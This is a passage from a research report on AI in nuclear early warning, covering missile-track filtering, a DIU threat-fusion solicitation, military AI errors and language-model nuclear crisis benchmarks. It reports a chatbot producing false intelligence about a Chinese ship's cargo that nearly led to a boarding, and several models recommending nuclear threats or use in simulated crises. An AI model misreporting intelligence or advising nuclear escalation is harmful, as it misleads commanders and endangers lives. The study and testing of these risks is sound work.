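If there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, an 80 per cent cut leaves 240, so a track that survives the filter still has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being a missile. The filter would have to remove 99.9 per cent of false tracks for a surviving track to be as likely real as false. Northrop's software would save crews a great deal of work, but something else would still have to do most of the discrimination between missiles and false tracks. There also seems to be no published figure for the share of real launches that the filter discards.

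The software is best described as in development and possibly in use. C4ISRNET's article *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) gave early 2025 as the target for delivery, and Reim reported that crews would start using it that year. Northrop Grumman's product page *Ground Systems* lists the software, but neither the company nor the Space Force seems to have announced that it entered service. In November 2026, Agahi still described it as something Northrop was developing in 2024.

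### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In a more ambitious plan, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for AI software that would turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Proposals were due on 24 September.

DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would assign events to particular actors, weapons or patterns of behaviour, and update its models of how enemy weapons perform as new data arrived. It would also look for relationships and predict threats "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

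Operators would see the output on visual displays, and other machines would receive it as a direct data feed to drive automated command-and-control workflows. Alerts would carry confidence scores and could be used with an analyst in the loop, who must act before anything happens; with a human on the loop, who watches and can step in; or with full automation. Every output would have to show its reasoning and the sources of its data. Companies would also have to give the government documents for evaluating the models and the data used to train and test them.

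DIU put numbers on some of these requirements and left others open.

| Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|
| Delay between data arriving and appearing on screen | 5 seconds at most, 2 seconds as the goal |
| Normal data rate | About 20–30 megabytes a minute |
| Data rate in a burst | Up to about 5 gigabytes a minute |
| Known software vulnerabilities rated critical or high | Zero |
| False alarms | None given |
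| Missed threats | None given |
| Match between confidence scores and actual accuracy | None given |

DIU does count evidence of better accuracy than existing systems, and testing against realistic cases, in a bidder's favour. But a company could meet every numerical requirement with software that is fast, secure and badly calibrated. DIU also requires, without setting a numerical threshold, "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together, even when the data are degraded. It presumably wants reports that stay accurate despite poor data. But a calibrated system should usually become less confident as its data get worse, and a company that took the phrase literally would build one that stays confident.

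The provenance requirement is the best safeguard in the document. If a commander could see that a 95 per cent score rested on one infrared satellite and an intelligence report, they would know that no radar had confirmed the launch and that the software had already factored the crisis into the score. But commanders might not check the sources, particularly in an automated workflow.

DIU does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the project in the context of missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which incoming missiles to use scarce interceptors on. A false alarm there might waste an interceptor, while a delay might let a missile destroy a city block, so speed and automation make more sense than they would on a conference call warning the president of a nuclear attack. But missile defence and nuclear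 warning rely on some of the same satellites and radars. DIU also says that other parts of the department could use a successful prototype under a follow-on contract without a new competition, so software tested for missile defence could later be used for nuclear warning.

No award for the Synthesis Engine had become public by early December 2026. On 4 December DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reported awards to Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake for a different effort, Project Hydra, which will link the Space Force's existing ground systems to share data. Snowflake said its part would use AI-driven analysis to build a common tactical picture. Snowflake had received its agreement in September, so DIU may already have chosen a company for the Synthesis Engine without announcing it.

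### What Strategic Command says

General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until 2025, was the most publicly enthusiastic of its leaders about AI. He said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and told Congress the next spring that AI would be central to modernising NC3. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* describes his successor, Correll, as continuing this push.

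Correll's newest statements, from August 2026, are less specific. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, he told Strategic Command's annual symposium that modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems were among the things the Pentagon was doing at once. This does not establish that AI is going into NC3. At an intelligence conference in Florida that month, he talked mostly about other countries' AI. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that it could help adversaries speed up cyberattacks and targeting in ways that shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation.

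"Decision advantage" could describe a program that schedules bomber maintenance or one that advises a president to launch. These statements show that two successive commanders favour more AI around nuclear forces, but not that AI judges, or will judge, whether an attack is under way. The United States has published no guidance on the limits of that use.

### China, Russia and the other nuclear states

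Chinese researchers fear American AI for the same reason Correll fears other countries' AI. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Emirati newspaper's summary of a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies, reports their concern that American algorithms could find and track China's missiles well enough to destroy them in a first strike. China's leaders would then have to launch on warning or risk losing the whole arsenal. According to the studies, leaders would have 90 seconds or less to decide in such a crisis, instead of the usual 15 to 30 minutes.

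The basis for the 90-second figure is unclear, since faster software on the American side would not make an American missile fly any faster. AI might shorten the time between finding a mobile launcher and firing at it, and it might persuade Chinese leaders that they could act on less evidence. But the figure reflects the researchers' worry more than any system in use.

Some Chinese researchers also worry about China's own use of AI. In a 2026 study, researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify false or misleading data during a crisis and lead commanders to make disastrous decisions. A Bulgarian summary of the same investigation, *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, adds that Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI could help protect China's nuclear forces. These views are more mixed than those in the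 2018 survey of Chinese writings, which concentrated on missed attacks. The Federation's workshop likewise divided Chinese opinion into four camps: concerned, optimistic, willing to accept risk and resistant to it. Together with the fusion studies that Richter and Tom collected, these sources are good evidence of research, but they do not show that an AI system is operating in China's early warning.

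Russia's best-known automated system, the Soviet-built "Dead Hand" or Perimeter, is older than modern AI. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once a person had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no working communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter followed fixed rules and left the last step to a person. Because it responded to explosions instead of missile warnings, sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. Public sources don't establish whether Russia has since put a trained model into its warning network.

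Governments may also have reasons to exaggerate how much they have automated. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with an imaginary crisis in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons over Estonia. They found some evidence, uneven across the three groups, that people considered the threat more credible or more effective when an automated system would carry it out. A state that wants its threats believed could therefore gain by hinting at automation it does not have, and its rivals might take the hint seriously. The Federation's participants expected states to assume the worst, for instance that an adversary had connected its launch system directly to its early warning system.

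| Country | In service | In development | Proposed or under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule-based fusion of warning data | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks (possibly in service) | Fused, confidence-scored alerts for people or machines |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | Combining several sensors in one model; protecting nuclear forces |
| Russia | Perimeter in Soviet times; present state unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
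| Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The blank entries probably reflect secrecy more than inactivity. The American row is the fullest because U.S. officials, by law and custom, advertise for bids and answer senators' questions in public.

### Would AI lower the false-alarm rate?

People who think AI would help can point to the jobs Agahi lists: filtering clutter, matching infrared signatures and spotting faulty sensors. Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who argue that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders more time to think, and others who warn that machines act so fast that a crisis could escalate before people could step in.

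The case for using AI to filter clutter is strong because false tracks are plentiful. There are no examples of attacks to learn from, but thousands of harmless events occur every month, so a model can learn very well what most of them look like. It cannot learn from them to recognize rare harmless events, like the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused Oko's false alarm in 1983.

The other two jobs would have helped less with the worst false alarms in the American record. Matching infrared signatures would not have helped in November 1979, because the data came from an attack simulator, and a program checking for faulty sensors would have found nothing wrong in June 1980, because the sensors were working.

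The best argument for AI may be that it could save time. In the simplified crisis calculation earlier, there was a 54 per cent chance that at least one alarm would still be unresolved at the eight-minute deadline. If software that gathered the evidence cut the average time to resolve an alarm from two minutes to one, that chance would fall to about 1.4 per cent. The calculation overstates the benefit by assuming that hard alarms speed up as much as easy ones. Still, a tool that helps people dismiss alarms could be very valuable even if it never raised one.

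Faster alerts help much less. Cutting the display delay from five seconds to two saves three seconds of the three minutes that Blair's schedule allows between detection and the warning teams' report. Saving whole minutes would mean giving people less time to check the warning, and such checks ended the alarm of November 1979. The Federation's participants worried that tools meant to give people more time to decide could leave them with less, because a quick analysis encourages a quick response.

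Opacity matters for the same reason. When NORAD's officers rang the radar sites, they could ask a question with a simple answer. If software raises an alert because of a pattern across video, radar and intelligence reports that no person could have found, officers may have nobody to ring to check it. Agahi adds that a model good at recognising launches may still take no account of the politics around them.

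Much of the disagreement comes from using "false-alarm rate" to mean both the number of false tracks or alerts and the number of false warnings convincing enough to reach a leader. AI will very probably reduce the first, but that may not reduce the second. Suppose that 100 false alarms include 95 that are easy to recognise as false and five that are hard. A filter that removes 80 of the easy ones cuts the false-alarm rate by 80 per cent but leaves all five hard ones, which now make up 25 per cent of the remaining alarms instead of 5 per cent. The danger is unchanged, or greater if crews have learned to trust whatever gets through the filter or have had less practice at dismissing alarms.

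### What evidence would settle it

Judging AI by its record in service would take too long. There were six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983. If AI went into use and seven years passed without one, that would be barely enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had halved. If AI really had halved the rate, there would probably have been about three conferences in that time, so showing the improvement would take even longer.

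Shadow running is a faster test, in which engineers feed the same live data to the old and new software, show crews only the old system's output, and compare the results. If the new software processed 3,000 real launches without wrongly discarding one, that would put its miss rate for ordinary missiles below about 1 in 1,000. Wars have produced hundreds of launches on some days, so the Space Force may already have enough data.

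That would leave large attacks and rare harmless events still to be tested. Testers would need attack simulations from a team that had no part in making the training data, so that the model could not pass by recognising the simulator it was trained on. They could test the rare events by replaying recordings of 1979, 1980 and similar cases, where these survive, after making sure the model had never trained on them. They would also have to measure how often the infrared and radar models are wrong at the same time.

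Finally, trained crews would have to work through both kinds of alarm with and without the software, to compare how many hard false alarms they pass upwards in each case. The Federation's workshop also recommended comparing AI with changes that don't need it. For instance, keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coasts cut the median risk by two-thirds in Barrett and colleagues' model. An AI system would have to perform well to match that. Nobody has yet published a result from any of these tests on a nuclear warning system.

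## Reported errors in other military uses of AI and automation

No tests on nuclear warning systems have been published, so the closest documented cases of machines misleading military staff come from conventional operations. The two AI cases date from 2026, and most of what is known about them comes from anonymous officials. In 1988 and 2003, American forces using older, rule-based air-defence computers shot down civilian and allied aircraft, and official inquiries explained how this happened.

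### A chatbot and a Chinese cargo ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, reported that American forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. The United States was at war with Iran, and an intelligence report circulating across the military stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

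The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Two of CNN's four sources said armed troops were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that AI had helped to write it and that the cargo was something else.

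| Step | What went wrong | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot combines the manifest with other intelligence | It misidentifies the cargo | Comparing its answer with the manifest |
| Analyst accepts the answer | A guess becomes a finding | A second analyst identifying the cargo without the chatbot |
| AI formats the finding | The finding looks like ordinary intelligence | A label saying that AI reached the conclusion, with its sources |
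| Analyst sends out the report | Other units take it as fact | A review of the evidence before release |
| Commanders plan the boarding | Troops and aircraft start moving | Asking for the evidence before moving forces |
| Officials examine the report | Nothing: they find the error | This check worked |

Some of the middle checks may have taken place and failed. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has said which verification procedures the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the intelligence.

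The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Officers who see an answer in a chat window know where it came from, but once the same answer is in the standard format, they trust it as they do the command's own work and have no obvious reason to ask how the analyst reached it. A summary that leaves out a classifier's score hides doubt in the same way.

CNN calls the error a hallucination, but the chatbot may instead have misjudged a real cargo, as a hurried analyst might. Some pumps, valves and special steels have both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot may have wrongly classed goods like these as meant for weapons. If the manifest listed nothing of the kind, the chatbot made the cargo up. Anyone who opened the manifest would notice an invented item, but spotting a misjudgement would take someone who knew how rarely such goods are meant for a bomb.

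American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake in 1993 without a chatbot. They were confident that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. The American and Chinese governments had argued for weeks before that search, whereas in 2026 an analyst with a chatbot could produce a finished report quickly. Several sources told Lillis and Cohen that AI had put pressure on analysts to publish faster, and one said that it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

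CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official said that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date are also not public.

It is also unclear why officials looked into the report. If a rule requires someone to examine the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked as designed, though late. If one officer happened to be curious, the error was caught by luck, and the next false report might get through.

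The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and there is no official account of the incident. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that within two days three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. In late October two House Democrats cited the incident in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots and asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. By early December no confirmation, denial or formal inquiry had become public.

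Many outlets have retold the story, but they all depend on CNN's four anonymous sources, so the number of reports does not make it more reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the vessel continued on its voyage, which is plausible but does not appear in CNN's article, and TechRadar's headline described the components as nuclear arms.

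The incident probably happened much as CNN described it, since four people familiar with it agreed on the outline and the Pentagon has not disputed it. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding might have found harmless cargo and led to an angry diplomatic protest instead.

The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That is probably too much to ask, because even the best models in the summarising tests added false information to about 2 per cent of news summaries, and human analysts make mistakes too. A more realistic rule would require a person to check the evidence behind a report before anyone moves forces in response to it.

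### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Iran puts the death toll at 175, according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*.

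The best evidence is the Pentagon's investigation, which began in March and is still unpublished. Bloomberg reconstructed the case from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom were involved in the investigation.

The school was on the target list because of outdated data. The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. American intelligence analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility in 2026.

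The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on *Los Angeles Times* reporting. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry.

The accounts conflict. *The New York Times* reported that targeting officials used a satellite image that was seven years old and did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the image was older than reported or nobody recognised what was in it. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the analyst's note never reached commanders, but the Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, said commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. There may have been two warnings. If commanders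 did see one, a better-connected database would not have been enough to save the school.

The role of AI is harder to establish. Central Command, which ran the operation, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of it, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that the command had relied too heavily on such tools. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people make the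 final decisions about targets.

Palantir seems to be right about where the error began, because the false label was in the database years before Maven processed it. But the software may still have made the strike more likely. Maven could have ranked the site highly because of the label, presented an old entry so neatly that it looked freshly checked, or helped planners approve more targets than they had time to examine. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of them earlier, but officials told Bloomberg that the order for a huge opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

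People had chances to catch the error. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. Shanahan, who once led the project that became Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians.

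A program that compared the target list with a public map might also have flagged the school in seconds. Some targeting experts want this kind of check, and Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the original intelligence for inconsistencies.

The case's most useful lesson for nuclear warning is that repeated review can fail. Several people looked at the site, but a second review that uses the same database can repeat the first one's mistake. Warning software also relies on reference data, such as lists of foreign launch sites, objects in orbit and the heat signatures of known engines. If one of those lists is out of date, fusing accurate infrared and radar data can still produce a wrong verdict, and every command post that uses the list will get the same wrong answer.

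The Pentagon has been slow to publish its report on the Iran school strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had postponed a related intelligence review. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said in October that the main report had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion, but this might have little effect because the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

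### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer labels each radar track using rules about features such as speed, height and path. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it twice labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, and Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing everyone aboard.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq might have had. A second check, a coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe, also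 failed. The Tornado's device did not answer, probably because of a power fault.

The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. It also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

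On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet that the system had labelled a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. Nobody was hurt, but of the three incidents this one may most resemble a nuclear crisis, because a machine's false label led the targeted pilot to attack in what he believed was self-defence.

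In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly and that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. In the 30 days the board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks.

Those figures show how much the base rate of real attacks matters. Patriot batteries fatally misidentified friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000. But because there were only nine real missile attacks, roughly 18 per cent of the targets the batteries fired on were friendly aircraft. The true error rate was higher than one in 20,000, since many sorties never came near a Patriot and the count leaves out wrong labels that did not lead to a shot. Real attacks are far rarer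 still in nuclear warning.

John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, blamed crews' unwarranted trust in the automation and their lack of vigilance. Such trust would be a case of automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments. The inquiry's account also makes the crew's decision understandable. They had one minute to act, the computer was reporting a missile, the aircraft had not replied, and they believed they would die if they waited.

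### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which replayed the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the Airbus as it climbed on an ordinary airline route and sent a civilian identification code, but the crew had told their captain that it was a fighter descending towards the ship.

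Fogarty's team traced part of the mistake to one operator, who reported a military identification code. He probably did so because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft shared with airliners, instead of following the Airbus. The equipment may have picked up the signal of a military plane on the ground. Once the crew believed the aircraft was a fighter, they appear to have interpreted later information to fit that belief. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led people to distort the data without knowing it.

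The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of Iranian fighters at Bandar Abbas. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. An officer suggested it might be an airliner, but the captain still believed it was hostile.

Aegis had correct data, but the ship's large screens did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from small displays or hear it from someone who had. To know whether the plane was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers in their heads. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

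A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, also tracked the aircraft, and its captain concluded that it was no threat. He was not in a gun battle, which seems to explain the difference better than the quality of his equipment does.

Accurate software does not always prevent a false alarm. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread the data, so a more accurate Aegis would not have saved Flight 655. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem of trusting a computer that was wrong. Training them to distrust it might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to trust their computer more. A display showing how a track's height and speed were changing would probably have helped the *Vincennes* crew, and perhaps the Patriot crew too, since neither aircraft would have kept moving like a weapon for long.

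Such errors have continued despite better technology. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other by "one to two plane lengths". According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group. He saw friendly tracks on a contact that others were treating as an incoming cruise missile, so, as in 1988, the correct information was on someone's screen. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* raises the question of whether the crew, the software or both failed to recognise a friendly signal in a later case.

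### How far these cases apply to nuclear warning

None of these systems was used to warn of nuclear attack, and their rules differ from those of NC3 in important ways. A Patriot crew could fire in self-defence on its own authority, while an American nuclear launch needs an order from the president after a conference call. The time available to decide differs less consistently.

| Case | Time available for checking | Who could order the action |
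|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Patriot crew |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Ship's captain |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown, but long enough to get aircraft into the air | Military commanders |
| Minab, 2026 | Years to correct the database, days to finalise the target | Military commanders |
| American nuclear warning, on Blair's schedule | About 3 minutes to the first confidence report, then up to 13 for the president | President |

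In both 2026 cases, people had more time than a nuclear alarm would allow. In the older shootdowns, they had about as much time as a warning team gets, or less. The extra time saved the Chinese ship but not the school at Minab, because nobody with authority used that time to look at the site again.

The known cases are also too few and too selective to give an error rate. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's generative AI platform in its first five months. Nobody has published how many of them wrote intelligence reports with it, or how many of those reports were wrong. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number.

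The Pentagon seems poorly equipped to count AI errors. In August 2026 three members of Congress proposed a department-wide programme to track AI incidents, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) presented as a way to learn from failures before they become catastrophes. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office meant to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Some of what the government knows is secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists a fully classified evaluation, dated 18 days before the Minab strike, of how the agency that analyses satellite imagery had adopted Maven.

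Known cases also lean towards false alarms, which are easier to discover than missed threats. If a chatbot wrongly reports weapons on a ship, a boarding party will eventually find out, but nobody boards a ship carrying weapons that the chatbot has reported as harmless, so that error may never come to light. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often AI causes people to miss a real threat.

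These errors are much better evidence of how a false statement spreads. Shanahan warned in 2025 that AI in nuclear command "and beyond" could create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of events. The report on the Chinese ship came from outside NC3, and a similar report about an enemy's missile forces could affect nuclear warning even if the warning system itself used no AI.

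Suppose a chatbot, working from intercepted messages and coarse satellite images, wrongly concludes that a rival is fuelling its missiles, and an analyst passes this on in a standard report. Officers who believe it might raise their estimate of the chance of attack that day from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the infrared satellites in the earlier example then gave a false alarm, the officers would calculate a 50 per cent chance of attack, although the correct figure would still be about 1 per cent. Under NORAD's old two-indication formula, the chatbot's error could have counted as the second source.

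In practice, NORAD would have more than one intelligence report. Radar that found nothing would be evidence against the alarm, but that evidence would arrive only after the president was on the phone. Checking where an intelligence report came from could take even longer, so officers would have to do it before any alarm.

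## Experiments on language models in simulated nuclear crises

A commander could receive a chatbot's false report about an enemy's missiles as fact. Staff could also ask a language model for advice on what to do next. Since 2024, researchers have tested such advice by putting models into simplified crises and recording what they recommend. The results are fairly good evidence of how consistent the advice is, but poor evidence of whether a model could tell an attack from a false alarm, because almost none of the experiments include a warning for the model to assess.

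### The first tests, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented nations, who could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Stanford HAI's brief on the study reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to the point of nuclear use. The most escalatory model was the only one not adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models produced some, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

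Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a Taiwan wargame with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

The models in both studies picked from a fixed list of actions. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, reused the Taiwan game but let five models write their advice freely. They asked each model the same question 20 times and compared all 190 pairs of answers with a program that measures how closely two texts match in meaning. The inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In tests, swapping words for synonyms gave 0.08 on average and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they set 0.25 as the threshold for a difference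 in substance. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model should always give the same answer to exactly the same wording. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that, for most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than chance did. A system set to zero would therefore look consistent to anyone who repeated a question, even though its advice still depended on the wording.

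### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on newer models, run by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios based on research into past crises. Of these, 76 concern how far to escalate in a conflict, 25 concern arms control, 25 concern another state's nuclear programme, and 25 concern whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied the countries and added extra sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

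In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or launching a nuclear first strike. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear force, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and that conventional measures might not convey how serious the situation was.

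| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts where all five answers agree | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
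| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of the escalation answers, and almost all of these were threats. The near absence of nuclear strikes is reassuring, but a threat made after a false alarm could also do harm. The threatened country would see no reason for it and might put its own forces on alert.

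A model's behavior in a crisis was a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Almost every answer from every model opposed building a bomb.

Jensen and colleagues had the models advise each of the nine nuclear-armed states in turn. Averaged over the models, 31 per cent of answers to North Korea were nuclear, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's figure for North Korea was 55 per cent. Seven of the eight models gave North Korea the most nuclear answers, while Claude gave more to Pakistan and France than to North Korea.

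Some of these differences may be sound strategy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and Jensen and colleagues decline to call them bias. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models evidently draw on what they have learned about each country even when the scenario doesn't mention it. A model that did the same while assessing an alarm about North Korea could assume a higher base rate of attack without its users knowing, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

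Some versions of the escalation prompts add that analysts see a threat to the nation's survival and that some officials favour a strategic nuclear strike. Both additions are opinions rather than new events, and worried analysts could easily include them in an intelligence summary. They raised the share of nuclear answers from 16 to 24 per cent for DeepSeek, from 13 to 17 for GPT and from 21 to 25 for GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. The two sentences always appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown.

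A list of five options cannot include everything a good adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues reply that planners also give leaders a short list of options, and that fixed answers let researchers change one thing at a time. To check how much the list mattered, they added "None of the above" to 17 prompts and asked any model that chose it to propose something else.

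The models proposed an action that wasn't listed in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. All 14 such proposals on arms control were for conditional cooperation. Two of the specialists compared each of the 40 proposals with the listed options, and for 28 of them at least one specialist thought the nearest option was the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Limiting the models to listed options therefore seems to distort the escalation results only modestly, though 64 answers is a small sample.

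### When the same question gets a different answer

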